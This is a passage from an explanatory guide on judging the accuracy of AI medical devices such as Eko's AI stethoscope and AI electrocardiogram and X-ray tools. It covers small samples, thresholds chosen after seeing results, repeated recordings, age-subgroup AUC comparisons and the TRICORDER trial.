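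That definition suits software designed to detect murmurs. It also put the doctors at a disadvantage, because a patient whose murmur they heard in person didn't count as a case if the recording failed to capture it. In the 2023 figures, the software flagged 22 patients with at least moderate valve disease on echocardiograms, and the doctors flagged 8. The reported sensitivities of 94.1% and 41.2% fit 16 and 7 of 17 audible cases, so both methods found some patients with valve disease who didn't count towards their sensitivity.

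A patient who wants to know whether the device will catch her valve disease needs its sensitivity measured against echocardiography alone. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues (2025), in *External evaluation of a commercial artificial intelligence-augmented digital auscultation platform*, measured this for Eko's murmur software at an American academic hospital. Overall sensitivity was 39.3% and specificity was 82.3%. Sensitivity was higher for the more serious forms of some diseases, at 88.9% for aortic stenosis and 63.3% for mitral regurgitation, a leak in the valve between the heart's two left chambers. The primary care study had different patients and definitions, so the gap between 92.3% and 39.3% doesn't measure how much the audible-murmur rule inflated the result.

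#### Who made the recordings

The primary care study compared a doctor using an ordinary stethoscope with a study coordinator using the digital AI stethoscope. A coordinator following a research protocol may make cleaner recordings than a doctor in a hurry. The doctors never used the device, so the study can't show how many cases they would find with it or how often they would overrule it.

HealthDay's *AI Enabled Stethoscope Detects More Valvular Heart Disease Cases* (2026) reports that several of the investigators also disclosed current or former employment with the manufacturer, Eko Health. *Improving Heart Valve Disease Detection* (Hardner, 2026) identifies the senior author, Rosalie McDonough, as the company's director of medical affairs. The Hospitalist reported that Eko funded the study presented in 2023, but that Rancier had no relevant conflicts of interest. Such ties are common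 in device research and don't make the counts wrong. As a useful precaution, the investigators hid the software's results and the echocardiograms from the doctors and the expert panel. Still, with only 13 cases, decisions about one or two borderline patients could change the conclusion, and it would be better if people without a stake in the product made them.

Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Eko Digital Auscultation For Structural Heart Murmur (FLEAT STUDY)* may provide an independent check. It compares the software's murmur result with heart disease on echocardiograms, using definitions set in advance.

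#### How the result changed and spread

The 2023 abstract had 369 patients. A later preprint, *Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Digital Stethoscope Significantly Improves Point-of-Care Screening*, had 368, with the same sensitivities and a P value of 0.002. The journal article had 357 patients, only about 3% fewer than the abstract, but apparently 13 cases instead of 17. With 17 cases, a paired test would have been significant however the other method classified the missed case (P = 0.004 or 0.01), but with 13 it might not be.

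Eko's page *Marketing claims and sources* still cites the 2023 abstract rather than the final article for the statement "Providers who use Eko are 2x more likely to detect heart disease." The abstract is about audible valve disease, not heart disease in general, and coordinators made the recordings. The factor of two is also imprecise. Based on the 13 cases in the final article, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two sensitivities runs from roughly 1.1 to 3.5, or from 1.0 to 3.8 if the doctors found the case that the software missed.

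The review *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Precision Cardiovascular Medicine* repeats the 94.1% and 41.2% as shares of all valve disease detected, without giving the small number of cases they came from. A reader would have to check the original study to learn that 41.2% was about seven people.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Small studies are especially vulnerable when investigators choose a device's threshold after seeing its results. Suppose a device gives completely random scores. Its true sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% at any threshold. But in a small sample, the scores of sick and healthy people will differ somewhat by chance, and investigators who pick the threshold with the highest sum will take advantage of that difference. Averaged over many such studies, they would report:

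| People in each group | Apparent sensitivity + specificity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 123% |
| 30 | 115% |
| 100 | 108% |
| 1,000 | 103% |

With ten sick and ten healthy people, this useless device would on average appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of about 62% each. The results for a device that works also tend to be too good, but usually by less, because they have less room to improve.

McDonald and colleagues chose their threshold retrospectively, which can inflate sensitivity and specificity. With 160 patients who had significant disease and 103 who didn't, however, even a useless device would have gained only about seven points across the two figures combined. The true figures are therefore probably no more than a few points below the reported 72% sensitivity and 82% specificity. The choice of threshold doesn't affect their AUC.

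The same optimism applies to everything else engineers adjust to fit their data. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied 514 patients in *Automatic Diagnosis of Left Valvular Heart Disease Based on Artificial Intelligence Stethoscope*. The review *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Precision Cardiovascular Medicine*, which appears to summarize this study, gives an AUC of about 0.85 for the 304 training patients and 0.76 for the 210 test patients.

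### Recordings counted as patients

A stethoscope study usually produces several recordings per patient, because doctors listen at four places on the chest. If the investigators analyse each recording as though it came from a different person, the study will seem larger than it is.

Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues had 4,081 recordings from 1,029 people, and 79% of them were usable. They gave a confidence interval of 37.2% to 41.3% for sensitivity. An interval that narrow would require about 2,200 independent observations of disease, more than twice the number of people in the study. The intervals for sensitivity and specificity together imply about 3,300 observations, close to the number of usable recordings, so the researchers appear to have treated each recording as independent.

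Recordings from one chest tend to be right or wrong together. The effective number of observations is approximately

number of recordings ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of recordings per patient and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient. If ρ is 0, every recording adds as much information as a new patient. If ρ is 1, the extra recordings add nothing. In that worst case, the interval for Eko's software would be about 36% to 43%, which wouldn't change the conclusion that its overall sensitivity is limited.

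In a smaller study, treating repeated recordings from the same patient as independent could be a serious error. If a device gave correct results on 48 of 52 recordings from 13 patients, the exact confidence interval would be 81% to 98% for 52 independent observations. If each patient's four results were either all correct or all incorrect, the interval should be much wider, from 64% to 99.8%.

Counting recordings instead of patients also changes what the sensitivity means. A doctor would probably refer a patient if any of the four recordings were abnormal. In the study by McDonald and colleagues, the algorithm detected between 57% and 75% of significant aortic stenosis from any one position, but 93% from all four combined. The 39.3% for Eko's software may therefore understate how many patients it would pick out. In the study described earlier of an app for irregular heartbeats, all 23 paired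 recordings came from one volunteer, and even many more from the same person could not show how well the app works on other people.

### Which small studies reach print

Suppose many companies test devices whose true sensitivity is 80%, each on 13 patients with the disease. By chance, 23% of the devices will detect the disease in at least 12 of the 13. If only those companies publish, readers will see several studies with sensitivities of 92% or more, all honestly conducted, and none of the lower results. With 130 patients each, fewer than one company in 1,000 would see a sensitivity that high.

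Small studies also make it easier to improve a result by re-analysing it. Suppose a study reports an AUC of 0.78 based on 13 diseased people, one of whom scores higher than only 40% of the healthy group. Excluding her, perhaps because her recording was noisy, raises the AUC to 0.81. With 130 diseased people, excluding one such person would leave it at 0.78. This may help explain why White and colleagues found so many published AUCs just above round numbers, although they did not show that small studies were responsible.

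Registration and a published protocol make it easier for readers to detect unpublished studies and unplanned exclusions.

### A larger study of aortic stenosis

*Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model Using Phonocardiogram and Single‐Lead ECG* (Saito, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) is a larger accuracy study of software designed to detect at least moderate aortic stenosis. The software analyses eight seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals recorded by a hand-held device called Cardio-EGG. The external validation included 951 patients at three Japanese hospitals, of whom 70 had the disease on echocardiography.

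They chose the sample size to estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points either way. Assuming a sensitivity of 80%, they needed at least 62 patients with the disease, as in the table above. They developed the software on 1,589 other patients and fixed the threshold before running the software on the validation group. The cardiologists who graded the echocardiograms didn't know the software's results.

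The AUC was 0.963, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.947 to 0.977. Specificity was 87.9%. The software found 65 of the 70 cases, for a sensitivity of 92.9%, with an exact interval of 84% to 98%. Sensitivity in the American study was almost the same, at 92.3%, but its exact interval was wider, from 64% to 99.8%.

With 70 cases, the researchers could also examine the errors. Three of the five patients the software missed were on the borderline between mild and moderate disease, and the other two had several leaking valves. It caught 25 of the 26 severe cases. Of the people it wrongly flagged, 21.5% had mild aortic stenosis, compared with 2.6% of those it correctly cleared.

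Even this study was too small for some questions. Only four of the patients with aortic stenosis also had substantial mitral regurgitation. The software missed one of the four, so its sensitivity was 75%, with an exact confidence interval from 19% to 99%. Saito and colleagues sensibly warn against reading much into that figure. They also suggest physical reasons why a leaking mitral valve might hide the sound of aortic stenosis. Those reasons may be right, but one missed patient isn't evidence for them.

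All the participants had been referred for echocardiograms, so Saito and colleagues say the results don't apply to screening people without symptoms. The PPV was 37.8% in these hospitals, where 7.4% of participants had the disease, and would be about 7% if only 1% had it. The software's raw risk estimates were poorly calibrated in the new hospitals until the researchers adjusted them using the development data. Several investigators were employees or board members of AMI, which makes the device.

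The Japanese study didn't compare the software with doctors using stethoscopes, so it can't show whether the software is better. The smaller American study attempted that comparison, which is more useful to a clinic deciding whether to replace its stethoscopes.

### What a small study is good for

A small study can show that a device is practical to use. The pilot study *Feasibility of detecting aortic stenosis with mobile phone auscultation data* involved 248 people, of whom 69 had aortic stenosis and 82 were controls. It makes sense to check whether a phone can record usable heart sounds, and how many recordings are too noisy to use, before considering sensitivity or paying for a trial of thousands.

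A small prospective study can also reveal gross failure. A device with 90% sensitivity would find eight or fewer of 13 cases less than 1% of the time, so a company that saw such a result could reasonably stop, or at least find out what went wrong. A good result is weaker evidence, since a device with a sensitivity of only 80% could easily find 12 of 13.

A perfect result in a small sample is easy to overinterpret. McDonald and colleagues report that their algorithm detected all 11 test patients whose only significant valve problem was moderate aortic stenosis, but they give no confidence interval. They calculated their other intervals by bootstrapping, which can't show the uncertainty here because every resample of 11 successes is also 11 successes. The exact 95% confidence interval is 72% to 100%. For moderate mitral regurgitation, the algorithm detected 75% of 36 test patients but only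 50% of 176 patients in cross-validation on the training data. They think this may be partly because more of the test patients came from hospitals and had other valve diseases.

A small study can help researchers design a larger trial by providing estimates of how common the disease is, how many recordings fail and how often the device and the doctors disagree. McDonough told Hardner that she hopes Eko will take part in trials that follow patients' outcomes, and British researchers have already tested the company's stethoscopes in TRICORDER, a large randomised trial in general practices.

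### Planning the next study

The most tempting figure to take from a small study is the size of the benefit, and it is the riskiest. To compare two tests' sensitivities on the same patients, investigators need approximately

n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

people with the disease, where δ is the true difference in sensitivity and ψ is the share of diseased people on whom the tests disagree. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result.

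In the American study, the difference was 46 points, and the tests disagreed on as many as eight of the 13 cases. A follow-up study planned from those figures would need 20 people with the disease, or about 550 participants in total. But if the true difference is 20 points and the tests disagree on 40% of cases, it would need 76 people with the disease, or about 2,100 participants. The study of 550 would then have only about a 28% chance of a significant result. A significant result would also probably exaggerate the difference, because only an unusually large observed difference would reach significance in a study that small. Investigators can guard against this by planning for the smallest difference that would matter to patients instead of the one the pilot found.

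For devices that report a risk, Richard Riley and colleagues developed sample-size calculations for external validation in papers published in 2021 and 2024. Investigators decide how precisely they want to estimate each important measure, calculate the sample size for each, and use the largest. The measures include the AUC, net benefit, the ratio of observed to predicted cases, and the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough. This approach replaces an older rule of thumb that asked for at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without it. Riley and colleagues argue that no single number suits every model and population.

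The calculation for observed and predicted cases is the easiest to do by hand:

n = (1 − φ) ÷ (φ × SE²),

where φ is the share of people with the disease and SE is the target standard error for the natural logarithm of the ratio. If the predictions are right on average, the ratio is 1. For a confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.25, the standard error has to be 0.114. At a prevalence of 3.6%, that requires about 2,000 people, including 74 with the disease.

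Investigators rarely know the prevalence exactly before they start, so if they fix only the total number of participants, they may end up with far fewer cases than planned. They can instead keep enrolling until they reach a number of cases set in advance, provided they don't stop early because the device looks good. McDonald and colleagues, who acknowledge that their test set was smaller than ideal, entered "n/a" for the intended sample size in their reporting checklist.

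## What age-subgroup comparisons can show

Many validation studies report results for younger and older patients separately. Readers can use these results to check whether a device ranks patients equally well in both groups, and whether one threshold gives the same sensitivity and specificity in both. They can also check whether the overall AUC partly reflects patients' ages. Many diseases become more common with age, so a device can achieve an AUC above 0.5 just by distinguishing older patients from younger ones.

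A device can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose investigators test 100 younger people, of whom 5 have a disease, and 100 older people, of whom 40 have it. At either age, people with the disease score on average 0.74 standard deviations higher than people without it. Older people also score one standard deviation higher than younger people, whether or not they are ill. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the average for healthy younger people, the expected results are:

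| | Younger | Older | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 77% | 73% |
| Specificity | 84% | 50% | 71% |

The device ranks patients equally well in both age groups. But at this threshold it misses 60% of the younger people with the disease and flags half of the healthy older people. The overall AUC is higher than the AUC in either group because of how the disease is distributed across the age groups.

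### An AUC of 0.75 from age alone

Now suppose a device measures nothing except which age group a person belongs to, and gives every older person the higher score. The same 200 people make 6,975 pairs of one person with the disease and one without:

| Person with the disease | Person without it | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Younger | 40 × 95 = 3,800 | Correct |
| Older | Older | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | Tied |
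| Younger | Younger | 5 × 95 = 475 | Tied |
| Younger | Older | 5 × 60 = 300 | Wrong |

If each tie counts as half, the AUC is (3,800 + 2,875 ÷ 2) ÷ 6,975, or 0.75. Every pair within an age group is tied, so the AUC for each group is 0.5. A doctor who already knows her patient's age would learn nothing from this device, although its overall AUC would count as "acceptable" on some published scales.

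Software can learn to do this even if it isn't given the patient's age, because many medical signals vary with age. The COVID-19 models whose control X-rays came from small children were an extreme case. Arteries stiffen with age, which changes the shape of the pulse wave, so a watch's software could in principle do this too. The rates of undiagnosed hypertension given earlier for the Apple Watch were 14% under 30 and 45% from age 60. At those rates, a watch that identified only the wearer's age group would have an AUC of 0.69 in a study with equal numbers from the two groups.

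### Taking age out of the result

The simplest remedy is to calculate the AUC within each age group. Broad groups only partly solve the problem, since "under 65" includes people of 25 and people of 64. Statisticians can instead model how the AUC changes with age. *Robust and flexible inference for the covariate-specific ROC curve* (2020) does this for a blood test that separates men with more aggressive prostate cancer from men with low-grade cancer or none. The AUC was 0.74 when the analysis ignored age. When the model included age, the AUC rose from 0.70 at age 55 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.87) to 0.83 at age 75 (0.71 to 0.93). The interval at every age studied included 0.74, so the test may not actually work better in older men.

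A single figure that allows for age is sometimes more convenient. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, proposed averaging the age groups' ROC curves, with each group weighted by its share of the people with the disease:

adjusted sensitivity at false positive rate p = sum over age groups of (share of diseased people in the group × the group's sensitivity at p).

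*ROCnReg* (2020) explains that the age-adjusted ROC curve shows the overall sensitivity when each age group has its own threshold, set so that the device flags the same share of healthy people in every group. The area under the adjusted curve is a weighted average of the groups' AUCs. This area is 0.5 for the device that reads only age and 0.70 for the first device.

Averaging can hide a real difference between age groups. If the AUC were 0.90 in the younger group and 0.75 in the older one, the adjusted AUC would be (5 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.75) ÷ 45 = 0.77, a poor estimate for younger patients. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) therefore recommends separate curves when accuracy changes with age, and the adjusted curve when people's scores change with age but accuracy doesn't.

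#### Age-matched controls

Investigators can also match controls to the people with the disease by age. If they pick 40 older and 5 younger controls in the example, the AUC of the device that reads only age falls to 0.5.

Matching cases and controls on age isn't enough on its own. Pearce (2015), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, calls it a common misconception that matching removes confounding by the matched factor. Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that investigators still have to adjust for age in the analysis. Suppose half the cases and half the controls are older, the AUC is 0.85 in both age groups, and older people score two standard deviations higher than younger ones. Analysing everyone together gives an AUC of only 0.76, because many healthy older people score higher than younger people with the disease.

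Matching also hides how much the device adds to what a doctor knows. In a matched sample, age alone has an AUC of 0.5, however useful it is in the clinic, so the investigators can't simply compare the device with it. Matching can also make a good device look worse than it is. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* explains that matching makes controls resemble cases in everything correlated with the matched factor. Arterial stiffness, for example, is correlated with both age and high blood pressure, so a device that measures it would separate age-matched groups less well than it would separate a clinic's ordinary patients.

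#### Comparison with age alone

If the controls aren't matched, investigators can compare the device with a model that uses only age, and then with a model that uses both. For the first device in this section, the AUCs are:

| Information used | Within each age group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Device | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Device and age group together | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A doctor will use the patient's age anyway, so the fairest measure of what the device adds is the rise in AUC from 0.75 with age alone to 0.83 with age and the device together. Looking only at the device's own AUC of 0.79 would overrate it, but subtracting 0.75 from that figure would underrate it.

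### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose a study has 30 people with the disease and 60 without it, and the investigators split it into a younger and an older half, each with an AUC near 0.85. Each half contains 15 people with the disease and 30 without. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of each AUC is 0.068. The halves contain different people, so the standard error of the difference is

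√(0.068² + 0.068²) = 0.096.

The two AUCs would have to differ by about 0.19 (1.96 × 0.096) for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true AUCs were 0.90 and 0.80, the study would have about an 18% chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, it would need about 105 people with the disease and 210 without it in each age group, seven times as many as it had.

When such a study finds no significant difference, its report should give the confidence interval for the difference. An observed gap of 0.02 would have an interval from −0.17 to 0.21, which is too wide to show that the device works equally well at both ages. To support that claim, investigators would have to decide in advance the largest gap they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit in either direction.

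Testing each age group separately can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that the device works only in one group when the study has no good evidence that age matters. Suppose the AUC is 0.70 in the younger half, significantly better than chance (P = 0.02), and 0.64 in the older half, which is not (P = 0.12). The difference between the halves is 0.06, which is not significant (P = 0.63). Investigators should test this difference rather than compare the two groups' separate P values.

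Comparing many groups also produces differences by chance. If a device works equally well in everyone and investigators make seven independent comparisons, they have a 30% chance of finding at least one significant difference. With 20 comparisons, the chance is 64%. Splitting one characteristic into more groups has a similar effect. With five age groups, each with 15 diseased people, 30 others and a true AUC of 0.85, the highest observed AUC would exceed the lowest by 0.16 on average.

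### An AI electrocardiogram in people under and over 65

*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested software that screens for a low ejection fraction in patients with left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal that distorts the electrocardiogram and makes it harder to interpret. The overall AUC was 0.899. It was 0.940 in patients under 65 and 0.884 in those 65 and over, a significant difference by DeLong's test.

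Age cannot explain much of the overall AUC, because patients with and without a low ejection fraction were almost the same age on average (71.4 and 70.9 years).

The evidence for a gap between the age groups is weaker than it looks because the 1,334 recordings came from only 468 patients. Judging by the average age and its spread, about a third of the recordings probably came from people under 65. On that estimate, the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors if every recording were independent. If repeated recordings from the same patient added no information, the standard errors would be 1.7 times as large and the gap would be about two standard errors, close to the threshold for statistical significance. The true figure is probably between these two.

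Lee and colleagues examined seven characteristics and found significant differences for three of them: age, diabetes and narrowed heart arteries. Three or more false positives out of seven would be very unlikely if the tests were independent and the P values correct, so multiple testing is less of a concern here than the repeated recordings.

Lee and colleagues suggest that younger patients were overrepresented in the training data. That fits poorly with their statement that the development patients resembled the validation patients, whose average age was about 71. Their other suggestion, that older people more often have electrocardiogram abnormalities unrelated to a weak heart, is more plausible. The gap could also come from the mix of patients. For example, the older patients would be harder to classify with any test if more of them had an ejection fraction close to the 40% cut-off. Ren,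 Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, likewise warn that a low AUC in one group may reflect the patients in the study rather than a fault in the model.

The study gives fairly good evidence that, in this hospital, the software was better at distinguishing patients with the condition from those without it when they were younger. It doesn't show that the software is unsuitable for older patients, for whom the AUC of 0.884 is still high. The AUCs also don't show how one threshold performs at each age, which can matter more. At its preset threshold, the software had a specificity of only 41.3% across all ages, despite an overall AUC of 0.899.

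### An adult chest X-ray tool used in children

*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) examined both the AUC and the threshold. The study ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, software developed for adults, on one X-ray from each of 958 children at a German hospital. A radiologist with access to the children's other results provided the reference standard, and a second radiologist helped settle any disagreement with the original report.

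| | Ages 2 to 6 | Ages 7 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 509 | 449 |
| AUC (95% confidence interval) | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94) | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98) |
| Sensitivity at the adult threshold | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Specificity at the adult threshold | 74.0% | 90.3% |
| PPV | 57.0% | 56.8% |

Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. Here the two intervals for the AUC meet at 0.94, but Agarwal and colleagues report a significant difference. The rounded figures give a difference of 0.05, with an interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.09.

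The threshold results are more useful to a hospital. The software found a similar share of the abnormal X-rays in both age groups, but it wrongly flagged 26% of the normal ones in younger children and 10% in older children. The PPV does not show this difference because abnormalities were more common in the younger children, which offset the extra false alarms. The published percentages imply that about 28% of the younger children had an abnormality, compared with 13% of the older ones. In a clinic where abnormalities were equally common in both groups, the PPV would be lower for the younger children.

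Because the younger children were more often ill, software that only distinguished younger from older children would have had an AUC of about 0.61 in this study. Weighting the two groups' AUCs by their numbers of abnormal X-rays gives an age-adjusted AUC of about 0.92, compared with the published overall figure of 0.94, so age contributed very little to the published figure.

There is also a good anatomical reason to expect a difference. Young children have a large thymus, a gland in front of the heart, and Agarwal and colleagues think the software may mistake its shadow for an enlarged heart. The study is good evidence that the adult threshold causes more false alarms in children under 7, at least at this hospital. Raising the threshold from 15 to 44.5 for all the children increased specificity from 82.3% to 92.4% but reduced sensitivity from 87.5% to 80.0%. The investigators chose the new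 threshold using these same X-rays, so it needs testing on other children before a hospital adopts it.

### A fracture tool with no difference found

Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, tested software that looks for broken necks on CT scans. They found no significant differences between three age groups in 328 patients:

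| | 18 to 45 | 46 to 74 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures detected | 37 of 41 (90.2%) | 41 of 46 (89.1%) | 62 of 68 (91.2%) |
| Patients without a fracture cleared | 66 of 72 (91.7%) | 58 of 61 (95.1%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Each AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, as it would for a yes-or-no result. The comparison therefore shows how the software's fixed threshold performs at each age, but not how well an underlying score ranks patients.

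Sung and colleagues conclude that performance was robust across age groups. The results are at least encouraging for sensitivity, but much less certain for specificity. The software raised false alarms in 12.5% of the patients aged 75 and over who had no fracture, and in 4.9% of those aged 46 to 74. The 95% confidence interval for this difference of 7.6 percentage points runs from about −4 to 19. A chi-square test on the published counts for all three groups gives P = 0.39, not the reported 0.78, but neither is close to significant. A real difference would be plausible, since wear and tear in the spine caused six of the 14 false alarms and is more common in old age.

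The investigators calculated that they needed at least 137 patients with a fracture and 137 without one to meet their targets for the whole study, and no age group came close to that. The software probably doesn't fail badly in older patients, although it may raise noticeably more false alarms among them.

The patients with fractures were older on average, at 60.6 years compared with 51.9. Ranking everyone by age group alone would give an AUC of 0.62. But the software's AUC was about 0.9 within each age group, so the age difference had little effect on its overall AUC of 0.91.

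#### Two other reassuring comparisons

*Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images* (Ohmachi, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.96 in people under 57 and 0.95 in people aged 57 and over. Acromegaly is a hormone disorder that enlarges the hands. The cases and controls had similar ages, so age doesn't explain the high AUCs. But the test set had only 57 cases, and if they were split evenly between the two age groups, the true AUCs could easily differ by 0.08.

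The sensitivities of 89% and 86% for the two age groups may not come from a single threshold. The six cases the software missed in the main analysis were all women, so its sensitivity in men should have been 100%, but it was 93% in the subgroup results. The researchers may have chosen a new threshold for each subgroup, or drawn a new random selection of each patient's photographs.

*International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues, 2026) compares much larger age groups. The research team included staff of AZmed, which makes the software. The software's AUC for bone and joint injuries ranged only from 96.7% to 97.7% across three age groups, the smallest of which had 2,182 X-rays. This is better evidence of similar performance across ages than the fracture study provides. However, each AUC is an average over several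 kinds of finding, and the youngest group runs from birth to 18, so its average could hide a difference within childhood like the one Agarwal and colleagues found.

### Safety, fairness and noise

Subgroup results are worth reporting because an average mostly reflects the largest groups. If 90% of a study's participants are under 75, a device could fail badly in those 75 and older and still have a good overall result. The pulse oximeters described earlier show how a small average error can cause many missed cases in one group. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, now calls for reporting performance in key subgroups, according to *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

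Feeney and colleagues' own results also show why small subgroups call for caution. They tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis on ultrasound scans, using three test sets from a Boston hospital. They compared subgroups by sex, race and ethnicity, but small age subgroups have the same statistical problem. Among Latino patients, one model had an AUC of 1.00 in two of the test sets and 0.00 in the other. The three sets contained four, eight and three scans from Latino patients, and the confidence interval for the average AUC ran from 0.00 to 1.00.

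Age comparisons can mislead even in large datasets. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tumour-detection models on 85,355 CT scans and found that they did worst in young patients. The main comparison used the F1 score, which is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the missed cases. F1 falls as a disease gets rarer. The device in the first two-by-two table of this reference, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, has an F1 of 0.73 when 20% of patients are ill and 0.24 when 2% are. Pancreatic tumours, which the benchmark covers, are rare in young people, so the F1 for detecting them in this group would be low even if the software were equally accurate at every age.

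Patterns that researchers find by searching the data are especially fragile. Ren and colleagues developed a method that estimates the AUC around each person by giving more weight to similar people, so it can use everyone's data instead of splitting patients into separate groups. They used it to divide participants in an American health survey into those for whom a heart-risk calculator seemed to work poorly and those for whom it seemed to work well. In survey data they had held back, the two groups' AUCs were 0.78 and 0.88. In 355,122 people from the UK, they were 0.76 and 0.71. If the researchers list the groups in the same order both times, the difference reversed in the UK data.

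Subgroup results are still worth publishing, although one surprising result may be noise and is not enough to act on. A hospital that stopped using a device in people over 75 because of a chance finding could deprive them of a useful test. But if the interval for that group's AUC runs from 0.00 to 1.00, patients and doctors can see from it that nobody knows how well the device works for them, which an overall AUC would conceal. Other researchers can also combine published subgroup results, even those too imprecise to interpret alone.

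Doctors and patients have to choose whether fairness means using the same risk threshold at every age or finding the same share of cases in each age group, and more data won't settle this. Suppose a doctor combines the first device's score with the patient's age and orders a scan whenever the risk of disease is at least 20%. This rule would find 95% of the older people with the disease and only 4% of the younger ones, because even a high score rarely raises a younger person's risk to 20%. Lowering the threshold for younger people would find more of those with the disease but send more healthy people for scans per case found.

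### Designing a study to compare ages

Age-subgroup comparisons are more credible if investigators choose the age groups before seeing any results, preferably for a medical reason such as the large thymus in young children. Otherwise they could divide the patients at 55, 60, 65 and 70 and report whichever cutoff gives the most striking result. They should limit the main comparisons to a few and label the rest as exploratory. With seven comparisons, they could require P values below 0.7% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false finding at about 5%. The stricter threshold makes real differences harder to detect, so it is a poor substitute for enrolling more patients.

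For each age group, the report should give the number of people with and without the disease, the sensitivity and specificity at the device's actual threshold, and a confidence interval for every estimate, including the difference between groups. Setting a minimum number of cases helps, but the minimum has to suit the question. Pollet and McDermott's cut-off of 40 people in the smaller group, which they used for comparing algorithms, would be too low here. Even with 40 people with the disease and 80 without it in each of two age groups, the AUCs would have to differ by about 0.11 for the difference to be significant.

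Recruiting people in their ordinary proportions can be very inefficient. In the example at the start of this section, 5% of younger people and 40% of older people have the disease, so investigators would need about 2,100 younger people but only about 260 older ones to find 105 cases in each group. Enrolling equal numbers of each would require about 4,200 people. Deliberately recruiting more younger people therefore saves a lot of work, though the investigators must then reweight the overall results to match the clinic's age mix. Feeney and colleagues recommend a similar approach for underrepresented racial and ethnic groups, since sampling more patients at random would add few of them.

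Few single studies will be large enough, so researchers also need to pool results. Ten studies like the one with 30 diseased people and 60 others could together detect a gap of about 0.06, while one alone could detect a gap of 0.19. The studies would have to use the same age groups and publish their results whether or not the differences were significant. Researchers should calculate the difference between age groups within each study and then average those differences. If they combined all the scans instead, and most of the young patients came from one hospital and most of the old ones from another, they would partly be comparing the hospitals. In the CT benchmark, the same model's F1 score could differ by more than 30 percentage points between patient cohorts.

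## Whether better accuracy leads to better care

Under the linked-evidence argument, if a device finds disease that doctors miss, and doctors act on its results, clinics that receive the device should diagnose more people than clinics that don't, and their patients should end up healthier. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction in a handful of randomised trials, with mixed results.

### An AI stethoscope in 205 British practices

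Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices in the UK. The 96 practices in the intervention group, with 701,933 registered patients, received Eko's AI stethoscopes and training to use them. The other 109, with 851,242 patients, continued with usual care.

The device records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms then report whether the patient is likely to have a low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation or valve disease. Doctors chose which patients to examine with the device, and did 12,725 examinations in a year.

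The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records, so the trial mainly measured detection, not health. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports 1,342 new cases in the intervention practices and 1,984 in the control practices. The rate ratio was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02. The raw counts give 0.82, so the published ratio presumably allows for differences between practices. The device didn't shift diagnoses from hospitals to the community either.

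This is an intention-to-treat analysis, so it compares everyone in the groups as randomised, even though doctors did not examine the great majority of patients with the device. It therefore estimates the effect of giving practices these stethoscopes, which is what a health service would want to know.

The trial was large enough to answer that question. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) published its protocol under the same title. They planned to detect a rise from 0.62 to 0.79 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, which they call a 22% increase, though it is 27%. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval is a 2% increase.

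### Comparing only the patients who had the examination

The investigators also did a per-protocol analysis, which compares only people who received the intervention as planned. It gave very different results:

| New diagnoses | Rate ratio, examined patients against matched controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
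| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

Thomas Lumley, a professor of biostatistics at the University of Auckland, explains how the researchers made this comparison in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). They could link only about half of the examined patients to their medical records. They compared these patients with the same number from the control practices, each of whom had seen a doctor or nurse face to face at least once.

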